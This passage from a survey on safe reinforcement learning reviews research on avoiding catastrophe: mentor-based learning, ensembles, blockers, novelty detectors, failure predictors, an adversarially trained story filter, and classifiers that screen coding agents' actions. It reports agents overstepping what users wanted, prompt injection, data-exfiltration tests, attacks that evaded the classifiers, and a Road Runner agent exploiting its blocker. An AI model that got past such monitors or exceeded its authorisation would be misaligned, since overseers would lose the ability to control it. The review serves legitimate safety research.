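The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in a world with permanent consequences, in a single attempt and while asking ever fewer questions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proved that it can, given local generalization and the usual assumptions about learnable policies.

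They called the basic obstacle the "Heaven or Hell" problem, which is the same as Kosoy's pair of actions. Their measure of regret compares the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same state and each then faces the results of its own choices. Some earlier definitions compared the two only on the states that the agent reached, so an agent in Hell could score perfectly because its actions there made no difference.

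The algorithm needed no changes to earn high reward as well. An agent can stay safe in any one environment while earning nothing, but an algorithm that avoids catastrophe in every environment the theory allows must have properties that also secure high reward. One explanation is that the agent never observes the risk. It can't tell which departures from the mentor's behaviour would be fatal and which would only reduce its reward, so it has to keep both kinds rare and small.

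Unlike Kosoy's result, this one covers infinitely many states and doesn't require the agent to maintain probabilities over a list of possible worlds. However, it only guarantees that the agent's performance will reach the mentor's, while Kosoy's agent can surpass a mediocre adviser.

### Learning with nobody to ask

As the number of AI systems grows, there may not be a mentor for each. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can only follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0 and teaches the agent nothing. Following the policy earns at most 1 but could lose any amount. The policy is known to do well in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from there.

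If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that tries the policy without considering how unfamiliar the situation is can have an infinite expected loss from its first step. When every situation is very far from the familiar one, even a cautious agent has no safe way to find out whether the policy works there, and no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss per step will approach zero.

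Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut gave an algorithm that draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the familiar situation, where T is the number of steps, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until it has evidence that the policy does harm there. As long as the mix of situations stays fixed, the average loss per step goes to zero. The radius grows slowly, reaching about 14 for a million steps, which limits how bad any single experiment can be. With L = 1, the worst loss inside the region is about 14, while the most the agent can earn in one step is 1.

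The agent still learns about harm by causing some. The guarantee suits a setting where the agent can make up a loss of 14 over the rest of its run, but it would not meet the strict standard. Liaw and Plaut acknowledged that no error in their model is permanently irreparable, because the agent can make up any loss over a long enough run. The algorithm also needs the value of L, so someone must know beforehand how quickly a familiar situation can turn into a dangerous one.

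## Did learned detectors recognise danger in unfamiliar settings?

In experiments from 2017 to 2019, learned detectors prevented some catastrophes in unfamiliar settings, but they were much less useful when the fatal mistake came several steps before the harm. The layouts were new, but the dangers, such as lava or walls, had usually appeared in training. Today's classifiers, which use language models, can assess dangers that nobody has labelled for them. Their published miss rates range from under 1 per cent to 81 per cent, depending on the test.

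### Familiar lava in new places

The most direct test comes from *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019). Agents could make mistakes freely in a limited number of simulated environments. Each agent then had one attempt at each of a set of new environments, with no further learning, and any catastrophe counted as unacceptable.

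The first environments were five-by-five gridworlds, each with one goal and one lava square. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for stepping on the lava, which was the catastrophe. Either event ended the episode. If the agent reached neither within 50 steps, it ran out of time, which Kenton and colleagues treated as an acceptable failure.

Even after training on 1,000 layouts, an ordinary DQN could play those layouts perfectly and still step on the lava in new ones. An agent, a goal and a lava square can be arranged on an empty grid of this size in 13,800 ways, so 1,000 layouts is a small sample. Kenton and colleagues cited earlier work in which agents generalised perfectly after training on 10,000 similar gridworlds, but designers can rarely supply that many versions of a real environment.

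One of the two main methods tried for making the DQN safer was a blocker. During training, the program recorded every state and action and whether a catastrophe followed, and a classifier learned from this record. The labels came from the agent's own simulated accidents, so no person had to watch the training. In the new layouts, the blocker checked the agent's preferred action and rejected it if the predicted risk was above a threshold. After a rejection, it checked the agent's second choice, and so on. If it rejected every action, the episode ended.

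The other was an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined. Kenton and colleagues trained nine DQNs separately, each from different random starting weights, and averaged their Q-values. The networks give similar outputs on the training layouts but tend to make different mistakes elsewhere, so averaging can cancel out one network's error. In one new layout, the lava was immediately to the agent's left. One of the nine networks would have moved the agent into it, but the average Q-value was highest for a safe direction, and the blocker also flagged the move into the lava.

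Most of the modified agents had fewer catastrophes than the ordinary DQN, even with very few training layouts. But with more than 100 training layouts, the agent with a blocker solved fewer new layouts than the agent without one. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the blocker was rejecting safe moves. On such a small grid, one such mistake can be enough to cut the agent off from the goal.

In a harder version of the task, the agent could see only part of the map at first and uncovered the rest by moving around. Agents that could see the whole map solved more new layouts but had about as many catastrophes as those that started with a partial view. Agents in both versions could see the squares next to them, so they had the information they needed to avoid the lava but failed to use it.

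The networks may have generalised poorly partly because they were fully connected. A fully connected network has to learn separately what lava looks like in each square. A convolutional network might have generalised better from the same layouts, because its sliding filters can recognise a pattern anywhere on the screen, as the HIRL blocker's did.

All the gridworlds had the same rules and the same lava, and differed only in their starting arrangement. Kenton and colleagues tested whether an agent could avoid, in a new layout, dangers it had already encountered. The Pong transfer test had changed the agent but kept the same game. Neither test shows how a detector would respond to a kind of danger it had not seen in training.

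### Lava at the end of a jump

The ensemble did not help much in CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the agent has to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava and trained five PPO agents on each of four sets of levels, containing 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. They combined the five agents by majority vote or by averaging their outputs. On new levels, the combined agents fell into the lava about as often as a single agent, with a slight improvement for those trained on 10 levels.

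The likely reason is that catastrophes in CoinRun are not locally avoidable. In the gridworlds, the agent reaches the lava one step after its mistake, but in CoinRun the mistake is the jump itself, and the agent can't change course in mid-air before it lands in the lava a few steps later. The CoinRun experiments did not include a blocker, but one that recognised only the last action before a catastrophe would have intervened too late.

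Kenton and colleagues then tested whether the ensemble could at least tell the agent when to call a human. Each of the five agents estimates the value of the current state. The alarm score combines the mean of these estimates, μ, with their standard deviation, σ:

U = αμ + βσ,

where α and β set how much each one counts. To take invented numbers, suppose the five estimates are 4, 4, 3, 4 and −4. The mean of 2.2 looks reassuring, but one agent expects disaster. The standard deviation of about 3.1 captures that disagreement, which the mean hides.

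They tested the score on 1,000 new levels. For agents trained on 10 levels, including the disagreement improved predictions of a catastrophe one step ahead. It helped less ten steps ahead, and less again for agents trained on more levels. Catastrophes were also much harder to predict ten steps ahead in general.

This limits the alarm's value, because one step before landing in the lava the agent is already in the air, and a human who takes over can do nothing. The human would need the warning before the jump, when the ensemble's predictions were less reliable. A late alarm could still help where a person can stop the harm at the last moment, but a blocker could stop it then too.

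### Slowing down when unsure

Two years earlier, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, had used disagreement between networks to control a robot's speed. They wanted a drone and a small car to learn to avoid obstacles by colliding with them, but only gently.

An ordinary safety classifier may label a completely new danger as safe. A classifier trained to estimate its own uncertainty has the same weakness, because it has learned to make those estimates only on familiar inputs.

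Their solution was to train several networks, each on a different random resample of the robot's experience. Where the robot has plenty of experience, the networks should agree. Where it has little, they should differ. Each network takes in the camera image and a planned series of movements, and puts out a number y that the system converts into a collision probability with the function L(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)). Kahn and colleagues combined the networks into a cautious estimate,

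L(μ + λσ),

where μ is the mean of the outputs, σ is their standard deviation and λ sets the degree of caution.

Suppose λ is 2 and μ is −3, which on its own means a collision probability of about 5 per cent. The cautious estimate is 12 per cent if the networks nearly agree (σ = 0.5) and 95 per cent if they disagree strongly (σ = 3), even though the average prediction is the same.

The system then multiplies this estimate by the square of the robot's speed to get a penalty, so halving the speed cuts the penalty to a quarter. The robot moves slowly when the networks disagree, and any collisions it has at low speed become training examples. As the networks learn and begin to agree, the robot speeds up.

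In a simulation, a drone had to fly past a cylindrical obstacle at 0.5 metres per second. A drone that ignored uncertainty approached the target speed but crashed at high speed while learning. Taking uncertainty into account made the crashes slower, but too much caution also slowed the drone's progress on the task.

To test whether the benefit came only from general caution, Kahn and colleagues replaced the uncertainty term with a constant. Small constants didn't improve safety, and a large one did so only by making the drone fly much too slowly. Raising the penalty for collisions didn't make training safer either. The benefit apparently depended on uncertainty estimates that indicated where the drone should be careful.

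On a physical drone, the method substantially reduced collisions, especially fast ones, although the drone fell short of its target speed. A human pilot took over just before each crash, and the program recorded a collision. On a physical toy-sized car, the method reduced crashes above 0.6 metres per second by 13 per cent. The car result is weak evidence because it comes from only two training runs per setting.

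This approach is useful when moving slowly makes a danger less severe. It would not help the cleaning robot near an electrical outlet, since a wet mop can cause a short circuit at any speed. The approach also allows some collisions by design, so it could meet the strict standard only if gentle collisions didn't count as catastrophes.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) tested the use of uncertainty estimates in avoiding pedestrians. In simulation, the system identified pedestrians unlike those in its training data and avoided them more cautiously than a system that ignored uncertainty.

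### Recognising that a scene is new

Disagreement within an ensemble is an indirect sign of unfamiliarity, and it can fail when networks trained on similar data all make the same mistake in a new place. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, doubted that ensembles could efficiently give accurate uncertainty estimates for inputs very different from their training data.

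They instead used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on pictures of office corridors can reconstruct another corridor well but will probably do badly with a forest. A large difference between the original and the reconstruction therefore suggests that the scene is new.

When the autoencoder detected a new scene, the robot switched from its navigation network to a safe, slower behaviour. In familiar types of environment, it could use the network to travel 50 per cent faster than with the safe behaviour alone. In new environments, it collected training data while moving cautiously, so those places could later become familiar.

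A major advantage of a novelty detector over a blocker is that it needs examples only of ordinary scenes, not of catastrophes, so it can react to a danger that nobody has labelled or imagined. But it detects novelty rather than danger, so new wallpaper could trigger an alarm, while an open tin of paint thinner in a familiar room might change the image so little that the autoencoder reconstructs it well enough to pass.

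The robot also needs a fallback that is safe in unfamiliar settings. Moving cautiously works well for a robot that can stop before it reaches a wall, but no fallback could have saved Hans and colleagues' gas turbine once the humming had grown too strong.

### Finding rare failures before deployment

A detector can also help before deployment by directing testers to situations in which the agent is likely to fail. Random testing takes too long when failures are rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that is worth using only if it causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. Confirming that rate by random testing would take at least 100 million miles of driving.

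Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to predict the probability that an agent would fail from a given starting situation. This was difficult because good agents produce almost no failures to learn from. One of their agents, which controlled a simulated humanoid, fell about once in 110,000 episodes after roughly 300,000 episodes of training. Collecting the many falls a predictor needs would therefore take far more episodes than training the agent did.

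They got around this by training the predictor on data from weaker agents. The humanoid fell much more often early in its training, and the program had already recorded those falls. The predictor was also told how far the agent's training had progressed.

To find a failure, the system draws a batch of random starting situations, picks the one with the highest predicted risk and runs the agent from there. It repeats this until the agent fails. Uesato and colleagues compared this with random testing on the humanoid and a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall. The table gives the median for five agents in each task.

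| Cost of finding one failure | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, episodes | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving, time | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes, plus 5 minutes to train the predictor |
| Humanoid, episodes | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid, time | 77 hours | 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor |

A simpler method would be to rerun every starting situation in which the agent had failed during training. For the humanoid, this typically took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. One of the five agents had learned to handle all of these situations but still failed in others, so the method found no failures, and a tester relying on it alone would have judged that agent safe.

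The predictor can also help estimate how often an agent fails. The system tests risky situations more often than they would normally occur, then gives each one less weight to compensate. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 per cent confidence, took 15,000 episodes with this method and 510,000 with random testing. Taylor's method for suspected catastrophes uses the same kind of correction.

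Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to choose the safest of 50 versions of the humanoid agent. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, which left no way to choose between those 36. With the predictor, they quickly found failures in the weaker versions and chose one more than three times as reliable.

The search depends only on how the predictor ranks situations by risk, so the predicted probabilities don't have to be accurate. Because the predictor learned from weaker agents, it usually overestimates how often the final agent will fail. But overestimating every situation's risk by a factor of a hundred would not change the ranking.

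Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that their method would not be enough if the final agent's failures looked nothing like those of the weaker agents. Road Runner is a likely example. The agent began dying regularly in the top right corner only late in training, so testers relying on records of its early deaths would probably have focused on other parts of the road.

The starting situations also came from the same distribution in training and testing. The predictor could find a rare body position from which the humanoid would fall, but Uesato and colleagues did not test whether it could predict falls caused by a new kind of hazard, such as a slippery floor.

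### A filter trained against human attackers

Four years later, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* studied a detector meant to filter injuries out of a language model's stories. The project, which Christiano had proposed, measured how much harder the detector became to fool after training against human attackers.

The researchers first trained the filter on 166,210 labelled story passages, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it on the failures they found. In the first round, contractors wrote passages that described an injury but got a low risk score from the filter. In the second, another language model paraphrased those passages to produce more examples. In the third, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

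The retrained filter was harder to fool. Contractors took an average of 26 minutes to find a failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The remaining failures also tended to be less blatant. One passage that fooled the original filter revealed that a character had lost his only hand. The worst passage in a small sample that fooled the final filter only implied a death, by placing a character's father in the afterlife.

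The filter did not measurably improve on ordinary story passages. It missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages before the attacks and 2 afterwards. With so few misses, even a test with 100,000 passages could hardly distinguish a better filter from a worse one, so the time an attacker needed was a more informative measure.

But that measure depends on the attacker. Members of the research team used the same tool with different strategies and found more serious failures than the contractors had. Attacks on the final filter also worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests they exploited weaknesses that three rounds of attacks had left in place.

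The low miss rate on ordinary passages also depended on a very strict threshold. The filter rejected anything scoring above about 0.002, which blocked roughly a quarter of the harmless passages. This did little harm to the stories, because the language model could write another continuation. A robot that has to act within a fraction of a second can't always try again, and may have no equally good alternative.

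### Classifiers for AI agents' actions

The closest present-day counterparts to the HIRL blocker are classifiers that check AI programming agents' actions before the actions are carried out. Claude Code's auto mode does this in two stages. The first stage quickly gives a yes or no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information at greater length and makes the final decision.

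Anthropic tested this system on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of overeager ones. Adding the second stage reduced false positives to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent, although with only 52 cases the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Saunders and colleagues had preferred to err towards false positives, whereas Anthropic accepted more misses to reduce interruptions.

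The classifier did better on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside the user's system, missing 5.7 per cent. The safety company Apollo Research later attacked the classifier and shared some of its successful attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. The improvement extended to a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, while newly missing about 2 per cent of those it had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

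OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar check for actions that would go beyond its restricted workspace. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the check approved 99.1 per cent of sampled real actions that users had approved themselves. It denied 90.3 per cent of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3 per cent of actions caused by prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a file or web page.

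These rates depend heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested Anthropic's classifier on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim was clear but its limits were not, and the system missed 81 per cent of unauthorised actions. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, the system also blocked 19.8 per cent of acceptable ones. Some of the misses occurred because auto mode allows certain actions, such as edits to files within the project, without sending them to the classifier. The classifier still missed 70.3 per cent of the unauthorised actions it did check.

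| Test | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| Anthropic, Apollo's attacks after strengthening | 7% | Not applicable |
| Trębacz and colleagues, overeager actions | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, prompt injection | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ambiguous tasks | 81% | 19.8% |

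None of these classifiers would meet the strict standard. If a classifier misses 17 per cent of dangerous actions and its mistakes are independent, it has an 84 per cent chance of missing at least one of ten such actions. Anthropic does not present auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

Like the Atari blockers, a language model used as a blocker judges a proposed action before it takes effect and trades misses against false positives. The HIRL blocker had to learn what a catastrophe looked like from a few hours of labelled frames, whereas a language model can apply written rules and general knowledge. It may therefore recognise that a command would delete a company's records even if nobody has shown it that command before.

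In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the risky step but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared record of earlier versions. The Atari blockers did not need to assess consent, because the forbidden zone in Pong was off limits whatever anyone had asked for.

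The agents in these tests also differ from the one in Road Runner, which trained for millions of frames with the blocker in place and earned more points whenever it got past the blocker. A programming agent in ordinary use doesn't update its network after each blocked action, so it doesn't learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes in the same way. The published miss rates might not hold if developers trained an agent with the classifier in place and rewarded it for finishing tasks. Within a single session, an agent can still try other approaches after a block. Auto mode limits this by returning control to a human after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total.
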